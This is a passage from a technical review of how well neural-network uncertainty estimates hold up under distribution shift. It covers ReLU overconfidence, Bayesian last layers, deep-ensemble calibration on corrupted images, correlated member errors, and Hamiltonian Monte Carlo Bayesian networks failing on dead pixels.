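*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested similar scores on real patients' data before the proof about ensembles. The task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. One database, MIMIC-III, covered 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, with a death rate of 13.2%. The other, eICU, covered 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States, with a death rate of 12.5%. The researchers calculated six statistics over seven time windows for each of 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate and blood pH, which made 588 features.

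Ulmer and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For predicting deaths, this is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. All but one of the classifiers scored between 0.82 and 0.85. They also used AUC to measure how well uncertainty detects out-of-sample patients. There, it is the chance that a random out-of-sample patient receives a higher uncertainty than a random in-sample one.

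The corruption test multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set, and was repeated 100 times for each model. Most models' detection scores fell to well below 0.5 as the factor rose, meaning that they were more certain about patients with absurd values than about real ones. The later theorem describes this shift in the limit, and the result suggests that the limiting behavior matters at finite distances too.

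Two classifiers, an anchored ensemble and a Bayesian network, did comparatively well. The anchored ensemble keeps its members diverse by tying each to different random weights. But the Bayesian network's AUC for predicting deaths was only 0.63 on MIMIC-III and 0.61 on eICU, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that it was uncertain because it had learned too little. Two models that measure how typical a record is, without classifying it, also detected the corruption.

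A simple range check would catch many corrupted values but not a new type of patient, so the researchers also removed groups such as women, Black patients, people with epilepsy and emergency admissions from the training data, then tested the models on them. Newborns in MIMIC-III were the only group that the uncertainty estimates distinguished from the training patients. Predictions for newborns were worse than guessing, with an AUC below 0.4 for most models, so the uncertainty estimates correctly indicated a failure.

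The uncertainty estimates gave almost no warning for emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, although the AUC for predicting deaths was only 0.71–0.74. Emergency admissions made up 87% of the stays, so removing them left little training data, which may account for some of the loss in performance. ReLU geometry is also a poor explanation for the lack of warning, because the held-out patients in these tests often lay among the training patients rather than far outside them. Even the models of typicality failed to detect most of them.

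Finally, Ulmer and colleagues trained classifiers on one of two patient databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and tested them on the other. A few classifiers trained on MIMIC-III detected eICU patients as new, but none detected new patients reliably in both directions. The missed detections did little harm, because the AUC for predicting deaths stayed at 0.84 or above for every classifier except the Bayesian network. Detection scores are therefore an imperfect test of uncertainty estimates, since a model scores worse for being confident about unfamiliar patients even when its predictions for them are good.

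### A Bayesian last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, offer a partial remedy for two-class networks. They keep the trained network but replace the single values of its last-layer weights with a bell curve around them. The gap between the two class scores then has a mean m and a variance v, and the confidence is approximately

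1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = m/√(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, the mean gap and its standard deviation, √v, both grow in proportion to distance. Their ratio therefore levels off, and so does the confidence, at a value below 1 that depends on how wide the bell curve is. The table continues the earlier example, in which the mean gap is 0.5r, with two possible standard deviations.

| Distance r | Ordinary network | Standard deviation 0.5r | Standard deviation 0.1r |
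|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.986 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.998 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.83 | 0.9997 |

A confidence of 0.9997 is below 1, as the theorem promises, but it is of little use as a warning.

The remedy often worked well in Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments. They trained two-class networks on pairs of similar classes and tested them on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks were 98.8–100% confident, while the Bayesian versions were 50.6–67.5% confident, nearer the ideal of 50%. But the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve partly to give low confidence on unscaled noise, so the test favored the Bayesian versions. Confidence also fell on in-sample images, for example from 96% to 76% for the CIFAR-10 pair. The decisions stayed the same, so the network may have become underconfident on those images.

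The proof doesn't extend to more than two classes, and experiments with more classes gave mixed results. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced the ten-class CIFAR-10 network's confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but left the digit network's at 99.9%. Treating all the layers as uncertain, with one particular approximation, reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%.

In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address the remaining overconfidence by adding a Gaussian process whose variance is negligible near the data and grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean gap, so z falls to zero and all classes end up equally likely, however many there are. The added variance comes from an assumption about distance and would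 be just as large if the network happened to extrapolate correctly. This may be acceptable to a user who wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs.

The linear pieces can even help a method that directly measures how familiar an input is. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model of how single cells respond to genetic or chemical changes, estimates the density of training examples in the space of the network's internal features. As an input moves outwards through its final region, its features also move outwards in a straight line, and under mild conditions the estimated density there falls to zero. The model then assigns almost no support to its prediction.

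### Drift towards the average prediction

These theorems all describe inputs that grow without limit. Many real shifts change an input's pattern but leave its size much the same, and then confidence often falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the class frequencies in the training data.

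Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with shifts that included digitally corrupted photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of familiar objects, skin-lesion images and product reviews. They measured each shift by training a small model to tell the new data from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the main network's predictions generally were to the constant. The trend also held for networks that output a mean and a variance, and their predicted variance tended to rise with the shift. These networks had learned their variance from the training data alone, so predicted variance can give a useful warning even in regions where the network had no training data.

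The drift occurs because, after training, each layer of the network responds mainly to the few feature directions that training inputs use. An unfamiliar input lines up less well with those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constants dominate the output. Kang and colleagues observed this shrinkage in trained networks and proved a version of it for a simplified ReLU network with inputs of bounded size. They also found exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they can't yet say in general when the drift will occur.

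The same classifier can become less confident when a pattern is unfamiliar and more confident when the input values are large. Suppose a ReLU network without added constants gives two classes scores that differ by 5 for an ordinary digit, but by only 0.5 for a rotated one. Its confidence drops from 0.993 to 0.62, as Kang and colleagues would expect. Multiplying the rotated digit's pixel values by ten multiplies every score by ten, so the gap becomes 5 and the confidence rises to 0.993. A sketch of a cat may therefore lower confidence, while a mistyped blood pressure may raise it.

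A drift towards the average does not guarantee a useful warning either. Accuracy can fall faster than confidence does. The average also depends on how common each class is in the training data. With ten equally common classes it is 10% for each, but for the patients in MIMIC-III it would be a chance of about 87% that the patient survives, which a doctor could easily read as a fairly confident prediction.

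Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training task so that predicting the average leads to a safe action. In their example, a correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0. If a network learns to predict these rewards for ten equally common classes, the average reward is −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains when its predictions drift towards the average. In tests on four datasets, such networks abstained more often as the shift grew. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because they had no reason to learn that abstaining could be the best choice.

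## Ensembles on corrupted images: members that agree on the wrong answer

Blurring a photograph tends to make a classifier both less accurate and less confident. If confidence falls as far as accuracy does, it is still a good guide to how often the classifier will be wrong. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which they believed to be the first large-scale comparison of UQ methods under distribution shift. Deep ensembles did best overall, but their calibration also worsened as the shift grew. As in the made-up cloud example, the members made many of the same mistakes, so the spread of their predictions could not reveal those mistakes.

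### A benchmark of distorted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They then tested the classifiers on distorted copies, using 16 types of distortion, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. The distortions didn't change what each photograph showed, so the original labels remained valid and the researchers could measure accuracy and calibration on all 80 versions.

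They compared seven methods:

- an ordinary network, with its highest class probability as the confidence
- the same network with temperature scaling, fitted on clean held-back images
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- a Bayesian neural network with a simple approximation to the posterior
- dropout in the last layer only
- a Bayesian last layer on an otherwise ordinary network

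The table gives the expected calibration error in percentage points. The median and upper quartile cover the 80 distorted versions. The full Bayesian network has no ImageNet result because it was too difficult to train on a dataset that large.

| | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
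| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Bayesian network | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Bayesian last layer | 13.5 | 27.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse together for every method. The Brier score, which reflects both, adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's score rose from 0.17 at the lower quartile of the distorted versions to 0.57 at the upper quartile, and the ordinary network's rose from 0.24 to 0.75. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would score 0.90 on any image, so on a quarter of the versions the ordinary network's probabilities were at best modestly better than a uniform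 guess.

The ensemble's advantage was clearest where calibration was worst. Extra weights alone did not explain it, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the standard ones. Five members provided most of the gain, and adding more, up to 50, helped a little.

Temperature scaling shows how calibration fitted on clean data can fail. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 2.2 points, better than the ensemble's 3.1, but at the upper quartile it was 18.0, worse than the ensemble's 11.0. Clean images contain no information about how much a given amount of blur will reduce accuracy, so a temperature fitted to them can be about right for a slightly blurred image and badly wrong for a very blurred one.

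Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in a dataset of online advertisements by randomly replacing categories. Temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7 points to 11.3. The ensemble's median was 10.0, so its lead in calibration error on photographs did not carry over, although it had the best Brier score at most levels of shift.

In an even harder genetics test, classifiers trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria were also given sequences from 60 classes they had never seen. The ensemble again did best, but even its predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable because a classifier with ten possible answers can't name an eleventh, but in principle it could have shown low confidence by spreading its probability over all ten.

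### Newer networks

The benchmark's image classifiers were residual networks, a design from 2015. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Distortion generally worsened both accuracy and calibration, but calibration declined more slowly in two newer families that do not rely on convolutions, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. For some recent families, the researchers thought the loss of accuracy was likely to matter more in practice than the loss of calibration.

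Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures with the best in-sample calibration tended to have the best calibration under shift. Ovadia and colleagues had found that better in-sample calibration usually didn't carry over to shifted data. The findings are compatible because Minderer's group compared architectures, while Ovadia's compared UQ methods on much the same architecture. Choosing a better-calibrated architecture may therefore help under shift even where recalibrating an old one does not.

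*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation networks had a lower calibration error on distorted ImageNet photographs than on clean ones, while older networks had a higher one. This could happen if the newer networks are underconfident on clean images. Suppose a network is 80% confident and 90% accurate on clean images, and distortion lowers these figures to 70% and 72%. The calibration error falls from 10 points to 2, even though confidence fell by only 10 points while accuracy fell by 18. The initial underconfidence offset the difference, but a stronger distortion could make the network overconfident.

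Artificial distortions may also be a poor guide to the shifts that classifiers meet in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with more realistic shifts, such as a different mammography scanner, a different staining procedure for tissue samples, or wildlife cameras in new places. Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembling improved calibration further, both in-sample and under shift, and worked best when the researchers calibrated each member before averaging.

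For single networks, the most effective step was adding a few unrelated images of textures to the calibration data. But gains under shift often came with worse in-sample calibration. A user who doesn't know how far the data will shift can't tell in advance whether that trade is worthwhile.

Calibration fitted only on clean images has improved too. *TrustMix* (2026), a method for recalibrating trained networks, had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error at the highest severity of distortion on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The tests included a vision transformer. But on some combinations of dataset and network, other methods had a better negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability assigned to each image's correct class. A method can have a small average gap between confidence and accuracy without giving the best available probabilities for individual images.

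### Errors that the members share

Whether an ensemble's spread gives a warning depends on how similar its members' errors are, and a little algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that, over many inputs, each member's error has mean zero and variance v, and that the errors of any two members have correlation c. One can write member i's error as

eᵢ = s + uᵢ

where s is the same for every member and uᵢ belongs to member i alone. The shared part has variance cv and each individual part has variance v(1 − c).

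The spread depends only on differences between members, and s cancels out of every difference. The expected squared spread is therefore v(1 − c). Averaging the members has the opposite effect, because it shrinks the individual parts and leaves s untouched. With M members, the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean is

cv + v(1 − c)/M

which stays near cv however many members one adds.

Take v = 1 and c = 0.9. The spread is about √0.1 = 0.32, while the typical error of a large ensemble's mean is about √0.9 = 0.95. The error is three times the spread, and the ensemble is barely more accurate than a single member, whose typical error is 1. Other correlations give very different results:

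| Correlation c | Spread | Typical error of a large ensemble's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The spread of a large ensemble matches its error only when c, the correlation between its members' errors, is 0.5. The spread is far too wide when the errors are independent and far too narrow when they are highly correlated. The same algebra applies to ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers. Researchers build diverse ensembles to try to lower c.

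The spread can even shrink as the error grows. If v = 1 and c = 0.5 in-sample, the spread and error are both 0.71. If a shift then raises v to 4 and c to 0.9, the spread falls to 0.63 and the error rises to 1.90. An ensemble that was perfectly calibrated on held-back data would look slightly more certain while making errors almost three times as large.

Random starting weights lower the correlation somewhat. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different random starts with variants of a single trained network, including variants made with dropout. Many different sets of weights fit the training data well. Training from a new start tends to find a different set, while dropout stays close to the original. For a given accuracy, the networks from different starts disagreed with each other more often than the variants did. This helps explain why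 deep ensembles beat dropout on heavily distorted images in the benchmark.

Networks trained from different random starts still often make the same mistakes. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained residual networks on halves of the CIFAR-10 training images and counted how often two networks gave the same wrong label. Networks with different random starts gave the same wrong label on 10.5% of the test images and different wrong labels on 8.1%, so when both were wrong, they agreed 56% of the time. If each had picked one of the nine wrong labels at random, they would have agreed only 11% of the time.

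Networks with similar weights agreed on wrong answers more often. Hepburn and colleagues made such networks by giving two networks the same start, training them on different halves of the data and blending their weights. These networks gave the same wrong label on 19.7% of the images and different wrong labels on 4.5%, so they agreed on 81% of the images both got wrong. Ensembles of these networks were about 72% accurate, compared with 78% for ensembles of networks with different starts. The data shift in this study was between the two training halves, and the test images were undistorted, so the results show how common wrong agreement is on ordinary photographs. It could be more or less common on corrupted ones.

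### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, a position paper, divide the shared error further. They start from a standard result in statistics. Imagine retraining a network many times, each time with a new training set from the same source and a new random start. For a given input,

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

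The noise, or aleatoric part, is the variance of the outcome itself. The bias is the gap between the true average outcome and the average prediction of all the retrained networks. The variance measures how far the individual networks' predictions scatter around their average.

The variance comes from the choice of training set and the randomness of training. The members of a deep ensemble all use the same training set, so their spread reflects only the randomness of training, which is uᵢ in the notation above. The bias and the effect of the particular training set are part of s and don't widen the spread.

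Very flexible networks can have bias as well. Training them on limited data requires regularisation, which discourages a network from following every quirk of its training examples. Regularisation reduces the spread among networks from different training runs, but it can also add bias by pulling them all away from the true relation in the same direction.

The usual split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty counts some of the bias as aleatoric, because a network's variance output learns to match its squared errors, including those that come from bias. If the noise variance is 1 and the prediction is off by 2, the learned variance is about 1 + 2² = 5. If the members' predictions have a variance of 0.1, the split gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 5 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.1, although most of the 5 comes from an error that a better model could remove. Someone who reads aleatoric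 uncertainty as pure chance would see no reason to look for that better model.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated this with a deep ensemble on synthetic data. The true curve oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left of the input range, and is simple but noisy on the right. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, so its predictions there were wrong. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty in that region was still low, and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was high despite the lack of noise. More data reduced the epistemic estimate but did not fully correct the predictions.

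With 100 training examples, the variance between the ensemble's members averaged 0.007, while the average bias was 0.147. Jiménez and colleagues compare these figures directly, which exaggerates the difference because variance is a squared quantity and bias is not. The square root of 0.007 is about 0.08, so the bias was still nearly twice the spread. To estimate the full variance, the researchers also trained ten networks from random starts on each of 20 fresh datasets. The full variance was 0.041, about six times the ensemble's figure, so the ensemble's estimate left out much of the variance as well as the bias.

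These experiments were in-sample, where mislabelling the bias does less harm to the overall error bar. In the example with a learned variance of 5, the total variance is 5.1, so the error bar is 2.3, which is about the size of a typical error even though the bias is mislabelled. Out-of-sample, the width of the error bar can be wrong too. If the prediction is off by 10 while the learned variance stays at 5 and the members still agree, the error bar stays at 2.3.

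Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out data from the training distribution would reveal the missed oscillations in their example, but not a bias that appears only under distribution shift.

### When disagreement does track error

Disagreement between networks can sometimes predict their error rate surprisingly well, even though networks share many mistakes. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data and counted how often their predictions differed on new images, which requires no correct labels. Two networks that are each wrong on 30% of images could disagree on 0% to 60% of them. But for residual networks trained from different random starts on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error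 rate was 33.7% and the average disagreement rate was 30.7%.

Two networks can agree on a wrong label even when their disagreement rate matches their average error rate. Disagreement misses those images, but it counts in full each image that only one network gets wrong, which adds only half as much to the average error. The two rates are equal when wrong agreements are exactly half as common as images that only one network gets wrong. If a shift raises wrong agreements above that proportion, disagreement will understate the error.

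Jiang and colleagues proved that the expected disagreement rate between two networks equals their expected error rate if the ensemble is calibrated for every class, where an ensemble's probability for a class is the share of networks that choose it. Suppose that, for each image in a group, 80% of networks choose "cat" and 20% choose "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree on an average of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of these images. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images show cats and 20% show dogs, so the average network is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them.

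If the data shift so that only half of the images in this group show cats, the networks still disagree on 32% of them, but the average network is wrong on 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%. Networks that all answer "cat" never disagree, no matter how many of the images show dogs.

The relation did hold under some real shifts. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four kinds of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in all but three cases, which were training on photographs and testing on cartoons, training on photographs and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

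A user with only unlabelled data cannot know whether a new shift will be another exception. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular in practice. Disagreement is guaranteed to match the error rate if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, but checking this requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the note.

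Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration could be assumed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even in-sample, and was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement was a useful sign of rising error, although the calibration theorem doesn't explain why it worked so well.

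Estimating a dataset's error rate is also different from finding the individual errors. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) simulates a team that can check only 10% of an ensemble's decisions and wants to find as many mistakes as possible. Each member's score has a random part that all members share and a part of its own, much like s and uᵢ above. The team ranks the decisions either by disagreement or by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which is high whenever the ensemble as a whole is undecided.

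In all 40 settings, disagreement found fewer of the mistakes than entropy did, by 13 to 65 percentage points, even though the simulated shift made members scatter more in most settings, which should have helped disagreement. Adding members widened the gap, from 13 points with three members to 57 with 50 in the settings with the most scatter. Averaging over more members removes more of their individual errors, so the remaining mistakes come increasingly from the error that members share, which disagreement largely misses. Entropy can catch such a mistake if the averaged probabilities are near 50%, but not if the shared error has made every member confident.

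## Bayesian neural networks: inputs that never varied in training

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share. In principle, a Bayesian neural network should do better, because it averages over every set of weights that fits the training data, not just the few that training reaches. If the data leave a weight undetermined, its posterior should stay as wide as its prior, and predictions that depend on that weight should vary widely.

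Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each weight has a prior of 0 ± 1, and x₂ was zero in every training example. The examples narrow down w₁ but leave w₂ at 0 ± 1. For a new input with x₂ = 3, the second term contributes 0 ± 3. The average prediction is the same as for x₂ = 0, but the variance is higher by 9. An ordinary regularised model would make the same prediction without reporting the extra uncertainty.

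Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) showed in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that an input that never varied in training can make a Bayesian neural network's predictions scatter, but can also make their average much less accurate.

### Sampling the posterior closely

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) approximates the posterior much more closely than the usual methods. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior probability. The algorithm repeatedly gives the ball a random push, simulates its path and records where it ends up. Each recorded position is one set of weights, and over a long enough run the distribution of these sets approaches the posterior. Each simulated step needs a pass through the whole training set, so HMC is too slow for routine use.

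Izmailov and other colleagues had earlier applied HMC to modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), using 512 specialised chips and computation equal to more than 60 million passes through the training data. On undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, the Bayesian residual network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary one. On copies that were heavily pixelated but still recognisable to people, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

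### Dead pixels

The handwritten digits in MNIST have black borders, and many pixels near the edge are zero in every training image. Izmailov and colleagues call these dead pixels. Let x be a dead pixel, w the weight that connects it to a unit in the first hidden layer, and r all the other weights in the network. The argument has three steps:

1. The unit receives w·x from this pixel. Since x = 0 in every training image, this contribution is zero whatever the value of w.
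2. The network's outputs on the training images therefore depend only on r. So does the likelihood, which is the probability that the network assigns to the training labels.
3. If w and r are independent under the prior, Bayes' rule gives a posterior proportional to p(data | r)·p(r)·p(w). The factor for w is simply its prior.

Each set of weights drawn from the posterior therefore has random values at the dead pixels. Ordinary regularised training instead estimates the single most probable set of weights. Under a bell-curve prior centred on zero, the most probable value of w is zero. Regularisation shrinks w a little at each training step, and no training example counteracts this.

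The difference matters when the border is no longer black. Suppose 100 dead pixels each change from 0 to 1, and each of their weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The input to the hidden unit stays the same in an ordinary network with these weights at zero, but in the Bayesian network it changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't cancel this amount as it would in the linear model. Since a ReLU never outputs a negative number, a unit whose sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an average output of about 0.4. The later layers therefore receive a signal unrelated to the digit. Izmailov and colleagues also prove, under certain conditions, that a strong enough signal from a dead pixel determines the class a sampled network predicts, regardless of the rest of the image. Different sampled networks can then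 predict different classes, each with high confidence.

The members of a deep ensemble all have weights near zero at the dead pixels, so their predictions can agree on the digit despite a noisy border. That agreement is appropriate here, but the predictions would agree just as closely if the border contained something important. A Bayesian last layer wouldn't change this, because the earlier layers would already have discarded the signal.

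### Any linear dependency

Inputs that are always zero are easy to find and remove, but the argument also covers less obvious cases. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image, with the common value x. A hidden unit then receives

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

so the training data constrain only the sum of the weights. Their difference keeps its prior distribution. If a corruption makes the first pixel brighter by d and the second darker by d, the unit also receives d(w₁ − w₂), which is random in the Bayesian network. Ordinary regularised training splits the sum evenly, because this minimises the squared weights, and the extra term is then zero.

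More generally, suppose every training input satisfies c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ = c₀ for fixed numbers c₀, …, cₘ. If a unit's weights w₁, …, wₘ and its added constant b have independent bell-curve priors of equal width, the combination c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ − c₀b keeps its prior distribution after training.

Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST. In directions along which the training images barely varied, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly, while ordinary training set the corresponding weights close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation worsened the Bayesian network's performance but not the ordinary network's, while noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

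A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so no weight belongs to a particular border pixel. The argument then applies to the patches that the filter covers. Moving a digit sideways produces much the same patches as before, and the convolutional Bayesian network still performed well. Random noise produces patches that break the dependencies found in the training patches, and it reduced the network's performance much more.

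Very small training sets can cause the same problem even in-sample, because there are many directions in which a few examples happen not to vary. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the ordinary one was 66.4% accurate. With 1,000, both were about 90% accurate.

### Accuracy and confidence on corrupted images

The table gives the percentage accuracy of fully connected networks on MNIST digits. The last column is for mean-field variational inference, a Bayesian method that takes less computation and fits a separate bell curve to each weight.

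| | Ordinary network | Bayesian, HMC | Bayesian, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| Added stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 | 47.7 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 63.3 | 70.0 |

HMC was less accurate than ordinary training on five of the six corruptions and less accurate than the mean-field method on all six, though sometimes only slightly. Some results for convolutional networks were worse. With one prior, the Bayesian network did no better than random guessing on fog and changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

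A less accurate network can still be useful if its confidence falls to match, but scattered predictions don't guarantee that it will. The HMC networks in the earlier study were good at detecting images from a different dataset. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, Izmailov and colleagues found that their smaller Bayesian network was better calibrated on average than the ordinary one. But it was much worse calibrated than a deep ensemble under heavy corruption, and worse than even the ordinary network on the most severe pixelation and impulse noise.

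Izmailov and colleagues also count excessive doubt as a failure, arguing that a good uncertainty estimate shouldn't indicate near-total doubt when an image is still clearly recognisable. Users who can send doubtful images to a person lose some time because of this excessive doubt, but those who need an automatic answer lose accuracy.

### An objection to the sampling

About four years after the first HMC study, Lucius Bushnaq argued in an online post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, that the study's sampler hadn't covered the posterior properly. Bushnaq reasoned that Bayesian updating should generalise at least as well as ordinary training, so a worse result suggests an error in the sampling.

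The study compared separate HMC runs using a statistic that is close to 1 when the runs agree. The statistic was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some weights. Bushnaq takes this as a sign that the runs jumped between regions of the weight space and spent too much time in small ones, whose solutions generalise poorly.

The poor agreement for some weights is a weakness, but it doesn't explain the main result. The HMC networks did better in-sample and worse only under shift. The dead-pixel argument also concerns the exact posterior, so even a perfect sampler would draw the weights on dead pixels from the prior. Better sampling might change how much accuracy the network loses, but it can't remove this cause.

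The premise about Bayesian updating also depends on the prior. Under the standard prior, a border pixel is no less likely to matter than a central one, and exact updating keeps that assumption when the data provide no evidence about it.

*Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) provides weak evidence on the sampling itself. In one example, combining ten HMC runs from different starting points did not considerably improve either error or coverage over a single run. This suggests that one run missed little that affected the predictions, but the result may not hold for much larger networks.

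### Changing the prior

If the trouble comes from the prior, one can change it. Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem in Izmailov and colleagues' tests, so they designed one around the training inputs. Their EmpCov prior gives the first-layer weights the covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. In a direction along which the inputs have variance σ², the weights have prior variance ασ² + ε. If the inputs never varied in that direction, only ε remains, and the random weights become very small.

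The EmpCov prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles for fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. For convolutional networks on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but hardly helped with fog or brightness, which shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant k to every pixel adds k times the sum of a filter's weights to the filter's output, so the researchers designed a second prior that favours sums near zero. This prior helped greatly with fog and brightness, but not with Gaussian noise.

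Both priors make the network less sensitive to changes that the researchers regard as irrelevant. For a climate surrogate trained at a single carbon dioxide concentration, a change in that concentration would be relevant. Because the input was constant in training, the members of an ordinary ensemble would learn to ignore it and could agree on the same heating rates after the concentration doubled. The predictions of a Bayesian network with the standard prior would scatter, correctly indicating that they were unreliable, but EmpCov would remove most of that scatter.

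The training inputs are constant in both cases, so choosing the prior requires knowing what a change in the input would mean. The choice matters less if the input varies in training, because the correct answers then constrain the weights. Lagerquist and colleagues introduced such variation by lightly perturbing their atmospheric profiles.

### Why cheaper approximations scatter less

A cruder approximation to the posterior can give better predictions, and the two equal pixels show why. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ to within ±0.1. Under the exact posterior, the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The mean-field method must use an independent bell curve for each weight, and two wide independent curves would make the sum too uncertain. The best fit under the method's usual criterion gives each weight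 a standard deviation of about 0.10. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.14, ten times too small.

The mean-field network therefore reacts less to a corruption that makes the pixels differ. This makes it more accurate when the difference is noise, but overconfident when the difference matters. Dead pixels are an exception because their weights are independent of the others in the posterior. The mean-field method can therefore reproduce their wide posterior, and it has the same weakness as HMC.

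Monte Carlo dropout also largely avoids the scatter. It starts from an ordinary trained network whose weights are near zero in the unvaried directions, and switching off some units doesn't make the others respond to a signal that has no effect on the full network. Good accuracy on corrupted images is therefore not evidence that these methods approximate the posterior well.

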